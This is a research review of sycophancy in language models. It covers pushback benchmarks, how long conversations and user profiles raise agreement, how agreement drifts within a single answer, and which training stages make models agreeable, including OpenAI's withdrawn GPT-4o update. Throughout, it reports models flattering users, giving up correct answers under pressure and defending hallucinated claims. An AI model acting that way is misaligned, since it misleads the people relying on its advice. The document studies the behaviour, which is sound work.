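If models stay consistent with what they have written, a model that has just given the right answer should be harder to sway than one that sees the user's opinion before answering. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, seemed to find this. They challenged three models on mathematics and medical questions, either before the model answered ("preemptively") or after, using four levels of rebuttal, from a bare objection to a fabricated citation. On the mathematics questions, models changed their answers in 61.8% of preemptive tests and 56.5% of tests with the challenge after the answer. They found no significant difference on the medical questions.

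The benchmark's overall sycophancy rate of 58.2% includes the 43.5% of all cases in which the model moved from a wrong answer to the right one. In only 14.7% of cases, it moved from the right answer to a wrong one. Agreeing with a correct objection is warranted, so about three quarters of the cases counted as sycophancy fall outside the definition used here.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found a flaw in the comparison of timing. At the two weakest levels, the preemptive rebuttal names an alternative answer, while the rebuttal after the answer says only that the model is wrong. They added the missing version, a rebuttal after the answer that names an alternative. Naming one raised the share of responses that matched the user's claim by 14 to 49 points in their main comparisons. When both rebuttals named an alternative, three of five tests on small open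 models reversed the original result, with models giving in more when the challenge came after they had answered. A fourth test kept the original direction, and the fifth showed no significant difference.

The position of a formatting instruction can also affect how often a model gives in. SycEval's challenge ends by asking for just the correct answer, concisely, so that a program can grade the reply. When Gupta and colleagues moved that request from the challenge into the original question, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 5.1 points less often, and a Qwen model was unaffected. On multiple-choice questions, moving a similar instruction and slightly changing its wording made one small model give in 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. A comparison between two models can therefore depend on where the formatting instruction is placed.

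The number of answer changes a study reports can also depend on the grader. *FIGS* repeated SycEval's strongest challenge on 400 questions and had GPT-4o and then Gemini 3.8 Flash grade the same answers. GPT-4o flagged 93 changes and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40.

SycEval also reports that models were "persistent" in 78.5% of sequences of four rebuttals, meaning that their behaviour changed at most once, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Persistence was almost as high for preemptive rebuttals (77.7%) as for those that followed an answer (79.3%), so it need not mean that models keep giving in because an earlier concession is still in the text. A simpler explanation is that the answers to some questions are easy to shift at every strength of rebuttal and others at none.

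*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test that avoids the naming problem, because the user states the same false claim in both conditions. Five open models answered 500 medical questions over 1.2 million trials. They sided with the false claim in 2.5% of trials when the user stated it with the question, and in 7.0% when the user stated it to challenge a correct answer. Four of the five models showed this gap. The 7.0% figure covers only questions the model had just answered correctly, which should have lowered it, so the real difference may be larger. Even with the verified answer in the system prompt, models gave in to 6.3% of the challenges.

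Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorsed a user's counterargument more readily when it came as a follow-up than when they judged the two competing answers side by side. Having already answered doesn't seem to protect a model from being swayed, and in many cases it makes the model easier to sway. This fits poorly with the view that later text tends to follow the opening position, although in these tests a new user message separates the model's first answer from its later response.

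Reasoning traces from two of the models suggest why. After a challenge, a model can reason about the medicine, the user's claim, or its own earlier answer. Sycophancy was below 2% when fewer sentences of the trace revisited the earlier answer, and reached about 77% when more than 40% did. Ping and colleagues note that this is only a correlation. A model already likely to agree with the user may revisit its answer to look for faults.

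When fabricated sources came with the question, the rate of sycophancy rose from 2.0% with no source to 3.1% with several. But when they came with a later challenge, the rate fell from 8.7% to 5.7%, and the traces contained more sentences assessing the user's evidence. These models gave in more often to a bare "I'm a doctor and that's wrong" than to the same claim with a fake guideline attached. The test stopped after one challenge, so it can't show how either effect develops over further turns.

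### Two weeks of chat and no argument

Long conversations with an assistant involve more than pushback. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students each use a chatbot for two weeks in one continuous conversation. The students sent an average of 90 messages, about coursework, recipes, travel, money and many other topics, and the average conversation was 34,000 tokens long.

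The researchers then used each conversation as context for ten new requests for advice. They adapted these requests from posts on a Reddit forum where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and each ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?". A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. For comparison, models also answered with no context, with unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length, and with a short memory profile based on the student's chats. The table shows the change in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points, compared with no context.

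| Model | Rate without context | Student's conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In three of the models, a few lines about the user raised agreement far more than the whole conversation did. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the response, which may account for much of the difference, as Jain and colleagues also suggest. In Llama 4 Scout the conversation had the larger effect, but the model produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations, which the researchers excluded. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more sycophantic after unrelated synthetic conversations, and Gemini 9 points, so in some models part of the effect has nothing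 to do with the user.

Two weeks of context did not make GPT 5.1 more agreeable, so that much context does not always have this effect. But GPT 5.1 was not especially candid to begin with. Without any context, it cleared the user of fault in 41% of cases, more often than Gemini or Claude did.

The study also tested whether explanations of political topics moved toward the user's views. They moved only when the model could infer those views from the conversation, and the shift was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Whether this counts as sycophancy is debatable, since an explanation can suit a reader's outlook and still be accurate.

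Bhattacharjee and colleagues separate the factors more clearly by giving 14 models the same 3,298 messages and varying what came before them. Each message was written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person. The changes below are in the rate of inappropriate agreement.

| Text before the user's message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
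| Profile, then 32,000 tokens of the user's conversations | +3.53 |
| Profile, then 32,000 tokens of science and coding questions | +2.42 |
| 32,000 tokens of personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| 32,000 tokens of science and coding questions, no profile | −1.45 |

The last row matters most for drift. If length alone increased agreement, 32,000 tokens of any text should raise it, but that much technical text slightly lowered it. Personal conversation raised agreement, even when the conversation belonged to a different invented person. A profile of the wrong person had little effect. The social character of the earlier text therefore seems to affect agreement independently of what the model learns about the user.

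The profile also had less effect when it was further from the message. It added 6.97 points when it came immediately before the message, but only 3.87 (the difference between +2.42 and −1.45) when the technical conversation came in between. So at least one source of agreement pressure weakens as a conversation goes on. The rise appeared in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

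How the user comes across in the message itself has a larger effect than any of these. Without any added context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those from users who seemed open to it. Whether the hot-sauce user learns about the $25 loss may depend more on whether they write "be honest" than on how long they have been chatting.

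Developers may still have reason to worry about long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. OpenAI was writing about people in distress, for whom a failure late in a conversation can do far more harm than a flattering review. Anthropic's stress tests begin after an older model has already been sycophantic, so they measure whether a new model can recover, not how the agreement built up.

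Jain and colleagues compared responses given a student's whole history with responses given none of it, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared 32,000 tokens of context with zero, so neither context study shows how agreement changes from turn to turn. An experiment that placed the same request for advice after 5, 20 and 80 messages from the same user would show whether friendly context raises agreement gradually, all at once, or only until the model has enough information to infer who the user is.

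## Why would earlier text pull later text toward agreement?

A language model learns to continue text the way similar text continues in its training data, and most writing that starts on one side of a question stays on that side. A reply that starts by praising a plan is therefore likely to keep praising it. But the same tendency should keep a reply critical if it starts that way, as the hot-sauce reply does. If a reply instead drifts from an accurate opening toward agreeing with the user, something besides consistency must be causing the drift.

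### Models stick to answers they can see

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether a model is less likely to change its answer when it can see that answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked for a final answer in a second turn. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice from a fictitious second model, and this advice agreed, disagreed or was blank. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown.

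When its first answer was visible, Gemma changed that answer only after opposing advice, and never after supportive or blank advice. This implies that opposing advice changed its answer about 39% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues also found that models give too much weight to opposing advice compared with supportive advice. This helps explain why models that had just answered correctly were still easy to sway in tests of pushback, where the challenge outweighed the pull of consistency.

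No one objects partway through a single answer, so it most resembles the trials with blank advice, in which the first position never changed. But those trials offered only a choice between two letters, so they could not show a position softening gradually.

Consistency can also lead a model to defend a mistake. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that were too hard to answer in one step, such as whether 9677 is prime. Both models started with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, then justified their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When each model checked its own false claims in a separate session, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%.

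The researchers named this hallucination snowballing. The models are old, and checking a proposed factor is easier than finding one, so consistency may not explain the whole gap. The pattern is also the reverse of the one in the hot-sauce reply, which began accurately and then moved away from its opening. Here the error came in the first word, and the rest of the answer supported it.

### Errors that lead to more errors

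In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's past mistakes make new ones more likely. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number in a dictionary it had been given, and added that number to a running total. The researchers wrote the earlier turns themselves to control how many totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried over in the sum didn't lower the measured accuracy.

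Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of injected errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. When the history contained no errors, larger models stayed more accurate over many turns, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100. But even their accuracy fell when the history contained errors.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. In Qwen3 models trained to reason this way, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right result instead of the most likely continuation. The models also don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may work on each turn independently. Their reasoning traces did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting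 other models to think step by step didn't remove the effect.

That protection may not extend to a long answer, because a model often reasons once and then writes the whole answer without reasoning again.

Self-conditioning also needs a first error. In arithmetic, a chance error of any kind can start the process. In an assessment, a chance error could be too kind or too harsh, and a model that builds on its own text should build on either. Without something that favours the user, some replies would grow kinder and others harsher, with little change on average.

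### A few words may matter far more than the rest

A common argument holds that long outputs are bound to go wrong. If each token has an independent chance e of being an error, a text of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With a 1% error rate, that is 37% for 100 tokens. A similar argument about agreement would assume that each token has a small chance of shifting the answer toward the user's view.

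Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens carry very little risk. They cite research in which only about 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, and they propose separate error rates for these "key" tokens and the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of key tokens. Suppose a 200-token reply has 18 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the other tokens are always right. The whole reply is then correct 83% of the time, compared with 13% if all 200 tokens carried the same 1% risk.

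The argument is weaker for very long texts. If key tokens remain 9% of the text, k grows in proportion to length, and the probability still decays exponentially, though more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues must assume that k grows more slowly than the text to get decay that is slower than exponential. They call this a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark.

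They also expect an error on a key token to do lasting damage, because later text will stay consistent with the wrong commitment. A few decisions would then matter much more to agreement than the steady build-up of friendly words. In the hot-sauce example, the remark that advertising costs often fall is such a decision, since it shifted most of the possible endings toward going ahead, though the sentence about shipping probably isn't one.

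This is compatible with self-conditioning. Every turn of the running-total task is a key step because it requires a lookup and an addition. Ordinary prose has fewer such steps, and an error in one may not affect the next. For example, the false birth dates barely affected the rest of a biography.

### Does the user's claim fade with distance?

The user's claim could be the second force, since it stays in the model's input while the model writes. Its influence seems to depend on where it appears in the prompt. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) gave five 8-billion-parameter models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer endorsed by a fictitious expert. They compared prompts with the same text in different orders.

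| Model | Sided with the claim when it came earlier | When it came closer to the answer | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 60% | 9.9 |
| Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct | 67% | 76% | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76% | 85% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 63% | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.0-8B | 34% | 36% | 2.6 |

According to the paper's main text, the claim moved from before the question to after it. In the appendix, the question comes first in both versions, and the claim swaps places with the expert's biography. Either way, the claim is closer to the answer in the version that produced more agreement.

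The order of the claim and the question, rather than distance, may explain the result. These models process text from left to right, so if the claim follows the question, the model has already processed the options when it reads "the correct answer is A". Keeping the order fixed and adding neutral text between the claim and the answer would separate the two explanations. The models also answered with a single letter, so the experiment varied distance within the prompt, not within a response.

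If distance does matter, the user's claim should lose influence as the answer grows. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured this kind of fading directly. Xiang gave small models two different prompts followed by the same human-written passage, then compared the models' internal activations at each point in the passage. Any difference had to come from the prompts. Beyond the first few layers of trained models, it shrank approximately as a power of the number of tokens t since the prompt:

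difference ∝ t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7

At α = 0.6, the difference shrinks by about a third each time the distance doubles, and by more than 90% between token 16 and token 1,024. The difference between two unrelated prompts faded at about the same rate as the difference between two prompts that varied by one word. One cause is that the prompt's share of attention is diluted as the text grows. If a model attended equally to everything in its input, a prompt of P tokens followed by i more would receive P/(P + i) of its attention. For a 150-token prompt, that is 75% after 50 tokens and 25% after 450.

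But Xiang held the later text fixed, and in a real answer the prompt also affects what the model writes. Suppose the second sentence of the hot-sauce reply says that the friends' enthusiasm is a good sign. The reply has now repeated the user's argument much closer to the next word. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes a similar process for factual errors, attributing some false answers to wrong premises and repeated wrong answers that strengthen a mistaken association. An answer that keeps restating the user's claim could therefore remain influenced by it, however long the answer gets.

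Repeated claims can keep their influence even after the user takes them back. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a user argue for a wrong answer over several turns and then withdraw it. The study tested 14 combinations of seven open models and two sets of factual questions. Retractions, instructions to disregard the pressure and requests to double-check fully restored the model's normal behaviour in only two or three combinations. Deleting the turns containing the pressure restored it in all 14. Control tests ruled out the length of the dialogue and the mere mention of the wrong answer as explanations.

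These results come from repeated insistence over several turns, which most single questions don't involve. Later text can also overcome the effect. When Shnaidman kept the whole history but added trusted evidence for the right answer, the models followed the user's wrong answer in 4.3% of cases, down from 41.2%.

### What else fades

The prompt also contains things that discourage agreement, such as the figures showing a $25 loss or an instruction to be candid. If their influence fades too, an answer could become more agreeable without the user's claim gaining influence.

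Instructions seem to influence a model less as the text gets longer. *LaPA²* (2025) examined methods that steer a model's writing with a prefix, for example toward a chosen sentiment. With one method, when the text was lengthened from 256 to 512 tokens, the first half's match with the requested sentiment fell only from 94.33% to 92.47%, while the second half's fell from 91.83% to 74.93%. Attention to the prefix declined roughly in inverse proportion to length, which fits dilution, but Xiang cautions that attention weights can be a poor measure of how much information the prompt contributes. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) suggests that a model may rely more on its own recent output as it attends less to the prompt.

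Fading can therefore reduce or increase agreement with the user. If the influence of a user's stated hopes fades like that of the sentiment prefix, the model should agree with the user less in the second half of an answer, but it should agree more if an instruction to be candid fades that way. When both fade, the rest of the answer will depend more on the text already written and on how the model usually writes advice.

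### A model in which agreement settles

An invented example shows how consistency and a second force could combine. Suppose each sentence has an agreement level between 0 (rejects the user's plan) and 1 (fully endorses it), and that

next level = 0.8 × current level + 0.2 × settling level

The 0.8 is the carry-over, which represents consistency. The settling level is the level agreement would approach if the answer continued indefinitely. It represents everything else that affects the answer, including the prompt, the model's training and the custom of ending on a friendly note. All the numbers here are illustrative, not measured.

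| Opening level | Carry-over | Settling level | Next four sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20, 0.28, 0.34, 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.36, 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.09, 0.08, 0.08, 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 1 | any | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 |

With a settling level of 0.60, an answer that opens critically becomes more agreeable. With a low settling level, agreement falls even if the answer opens warmly. A carry-over of 1 means pure consistency, so agreement stays at its opening level throughout. If the carry-over is 0, agreement reaches the settling level in the second sentence.

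Starting from x₀, with a settling level of s, the level after t more sentences is

x_t = s + (x₀ − s) × 0.8^t

The distance from the settling level halves about every three sentences. The first reply in the table reaches 0.40 by its fifth sentence and would reach 0.58 by its fifteenth. Longer replies would therefore end closer to the user's view, even though the same rule applies to every sentence.

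In this model, consistency slows the drift. Earlier text keeps agreement high once it has risen, but agreement rises because the settling level is high. Training may have raised that level by making encouragement the default, and it might also correct the opening of an answer more than the rest. Each concession would lead to a larger one only if the carry-over exceeded 1. But then an answer that opened below the settling level would become more critical with each sentence, so the hot-sauce objection still would not turn into encouragement.

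### What is known about carry-over between turns

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, fitted a model of the same form to conversations. They asked models to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules while the user made increasingly conflicting requests, and measured how far each model's token probabilities diverged from GPT-4.1's. They then related the change in divergence D from one turn to the next to its current level:

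D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b × D_t

The settling level is −a/b and the carry-over is 1 + b. For Llama-3.1-70B, a was 15.507 and b was −1.049, so the settling level was 14.8 and the carry-over was −0.05. For the 8-billion-parameter version, b was −1.432, so the carry-over was −0.43 and a low score tended to follow a high one on the next turn.

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative values of b as evidence of a force that returns the model to an equilibrium. But b would also be near −1 if each turn's score varied independently around a fixed average, with no such force. The conversations lasted only eight turns, so the estimates are rough. They do show divergence levelling off instead of growing without limit, but this is divergence from GPT-4.1, which is different from agreement with a user.

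*The Assistant Axis* (2026) also points to weak carry-over between turns. It used three open models' activations to measure how closely they kept to their usual assistant persona. The latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next response fell on this scale, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. Each new message may largely reset the level at which responses settle. No new message arrives mid-answer, and neighbouring sentences are usually more closely connected than neighbouring turns, so carry-over within an answer could be much stronger.

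### Estimating the two numbers

The simplest data would be sentence-by-sentence agreement scores for many replies to the same prompt. A researcher could plot each sentence's score against the score of the one before it and fit a straight line. The slope estimates the carry-over, and the intercept divided by (1 − slope) estimates the settling level. In the first row of the table, the slope is 0.8 and the intercept is 0.12, so the settling level is 0.12/0.2 = 0.60.

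Errors by the judge would distort both estimates. If random errors made up half of the variation in the scores, a true slope of 0.8 would be estimated as 0.4. For replies whose scores are still rising, the estimated settling level would also be too low. Lasting differences between replies would bias the slope upward, because a reply that is friendlier throughout has high scores in neighbouring sentences even if neither sentence affects the other.

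Assigning the opening at random would largely avoid these problems. A researcher could start half of the replies with a stern sentence that scores 0.10 and half with a warm one that scores 0.90, let the model continue, and average the scores at each position. With the invented numbers, the second sentences would average 0.20 and 0.84. The gap would shrink from 0.80 to 0.64, and the carry-over is the second gap divided by the first, 0.8. In long enough replies, both averages would approach 0.60.

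The ratio should also stay about the same from one sentence to the next. If the gap barely shrinks for six sentences and then closes in the last one, the cause is more likely how answers usually end than a steady pull toward one level.

Repeating the experiment with a control prompt, in which the user gives no view, would show how much of the settling level is due to the user's opinion. If replies settle at 0.60 when the user is convinced of the plan and at 0.35 with the control prompt, the opinion accounts for 0.25. The other 0.35 reflects the plan itself and how the model usually writes about such plans.

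## Which stages of training make models agreeable?

The level of agreement that a reply settles toward depends partly on training. Studies from 2026 that test models after each stage of training find that much of the agreement is already there after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). How much preference training adds depends on the model, the data and the kind of pressure. These findings complicate the usual explanation, accepted by most of the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues, that high agreement comes from preference training. On this account, people like answers that agree with them, a reward model learns this preference from their judgements, and training pushes the model toward answers that score well.

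### Do people prefer agreeable answers?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, a public set of human judgements that Anthropic collected. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

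Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored how far each answer validated the user, in HH-RLHF and two other datasets.

| Dataset | Preferred answer validates more | Equally | Less | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

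Excluding ties, people chose the more validating answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This preference is weak, and some of it is warranted. For valid factual claims, the difference was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF, +14.2 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. The results varied more across datasets for invalid claims on moral and interpersonal matters, where the differences were +3.4, +23.4 and −2.3 points, in the same order.

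So the datasets don't all pass on the same human preference for agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest a possible reason. People who hold a misconception tend to prefer answers that share it, so the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. Chatbot Arena users do both, and its +23.4 fits the conjecture, but nobody has tested it directly.

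Reward models can have the same bias. Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, since each sycophantic answer was the one that another reward model rated best out of 4,096 attempts. The bare corrections explained nothing, so the 95% may partly reflect a bias toward detail.

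### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira and colleagues work out what happens when training optimises a model against a tilted reward. Suppose a fraction p of the model's answers to some prompt agree with the user. In the idealised version of preference training, an answer with reward r becomes more likely in proportion to e^(βr), where β is the strength of the optimisation. The new share of agreeing answers is

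p′ = p × m₁ / [p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀]

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over the others. When β is small, this simplifies to

p′ − p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for not agreeing)

If 30% of replies to the hot-sauce user recommend going ahead, and the reward model scores those replies one point higher than the rest, preference training with β = 1 raises their share to 54%. If only 1% had recommended going ahead, the share would rise to 2.7%. The effect of a tilted reward therefore depends on how often the model already agrees, so the earlier stages of training are important even if preference training does the amplifying.

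The average reward can also be misleading when optimisation is strong. Suppose one in ten agreeing replies scores 5, the other nine score −1, and every objecting reply scores 0. Agreeing replies score lower on average, at −0.4, and under weak optimisation (β = 0.1) their share falls from 30% to 29.6%. Under strong optimisation (β = 1) it rises to 87%, because the few replies that score 5 become much more common.

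To see how often rewards tilt toward agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer, and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Correcting answers scored higher on most prompts, so the overall effect of training depends on how the two groups of prompts balance out. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose on the prompts where rewards tilted toward agreement and fell on the others. This result is nearly guaranteed when the same reward both measures the tilt and picks the answer, so it confirms the arithmetic more than it explains real training runs.

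Experiments with real models have given mixed results. Sharma and colleagues followed Claude 2 through reinforcement learning and found that it increasingly gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated mistakes and agreed with wrong suggestions less often. They also noted that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed.

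Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with an AI judge in place of human raters. From 3,602 values, they selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one grading rubric that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

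The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately with each of the 40 rubrics, reinforcing the answers that the judge scored above average for their prompt. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the rubrics that emphasised a value and 36.93% with the opposite ones, a gap of 2.95 points. With a neutral judge, it was 37.89%. The gap was positive for all 20 values. The average gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, and was still growing when training stopped. Twenty values chosen at random moved agreement in both directions, so the result shows what a badly worded rubric can do rather than the typical effect.

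Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update it withdrew in April 2025, that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects.

OpenAI's longer account, published on 2 May, describes several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

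The new model did well in offline evaluations, and users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the model anyway. OpenAI then changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and later withdrew the update.

This is the best real-world evidence that a reward can make a deployed model more sycophantic. It also suggests that reinforcement learning had been limiting sycophancy until then. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings.

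### Scores after each stage

Few developers release checkpoints, the versions of a model they save between training stages. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers do, using three benchmarks. The pushback test, SycEval, measures how often a model abandons a right answer for a wrong one. The opinion test measures how often it sides with a user's stated view, where 50% is neutral. The social test, ELEPHANT, scores replies for validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's framing. A base model has had neither SFT nor preference training.

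| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
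| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint already scores at least 92% as high as the model does after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The average change across all nine, including the cases where the score fell, was only +0.3 points.

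Three of the four increases are in OLMo 3, but the largest of the four is Tülu 3's 7.2 points on opinions. OLMo 3 had an even larger rise, 11.7 points on opinions, in its last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which follows preference training. Yang and colleagues don't identify the cause. They couldn't examine the answers behind this rise because the developers released only the prompts and rewards for that stage.

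The 92% figure somewhat overstates how much of the models' agreeableness was already present after SFT, because it compares whole scores, and a model that ignored the user would still score about 50% on the opinion test. Counting only points above 50%, Tülu 3 after SFT had 83% of the agreeableness it showed later, and OLMo 3 had only 68% of its final level.

The social scores in the table also leave out some of the published measures. One is how often a model avoids giving direct guidance to posters whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. Preference training raised this share from 66% to 84% in OLMo 3 and from 67% to 83% in Tülu 3. OLMo 3 also accepted the poster's framing less often, down from 88% to 71%. Averaging all seven measures turns Tülu 3's 0.8-point fall into a 1.5-point rise and reduces OLMo 3's rise from 4.0 points to 1.2. The general finding still holds, but a small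 change in the average can hide large changes in how a model responds to someone who is at fault.

SFT had a bigger effect on ordinary advice. On open-ended requests, base models validated the user's feelings in 22–30% of replies, compared with 65–84% for the SFT checkpoints and 19% for humans. Many of the base models' replies were incoherent, and the rate among the coherent ones was 37–47%, so part of the increase comes from learning to write coherent replies.

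Yang and colleagues also tried to trace sycophancy to particular training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four top-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT data.

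This evidence is much weaker than the benchmark scores. For two of the models, the top dataset consisted of math problems about invented people, including one in which Mr. Johnson takes his children to the pool. The direction seems to respond to named people and cheerful wording, neither of which is sycophancy.

The results also don't rule out human preferences as a cause. Much of the SFT data comes from larger models that have had preference training themselves. A small model could learn from their answers a habit that the larger models got from preference training, and this would look like an effect of SFT in the checkpoint scores.

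### Deferring to a claim and backing down

The pushback scores in the table are lower for the SFT checkpoints than for the base models. This could mean that SFT made models firmer, but the test's format may explain part of the drop. When Yang and colleagues challenged a base model's answer, they ended the prompt with the words "Revised Answer:", which invites a revision.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families in a way that separates firmness from influence. On multiple-choice questions, they measured how far the model's own answer led a suggested alternative, and how much of that lead the suggestion removed:

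lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, a base model with a lead of 2 switches if a suggestion pushes it by 3. If later training raises the lead to 8 and the push to 4, the model keeps its answer, even though the suggestion now influences it more. Post-training, meaning all training after the base model, increased leads by a factor of about two to twenty.

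Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. For example, a professor's claim influenced them more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons between kinds of suggestion on four datasets, and the direction of the difference was the same in the base models and the released models trained from them in 196 of 200 cases.

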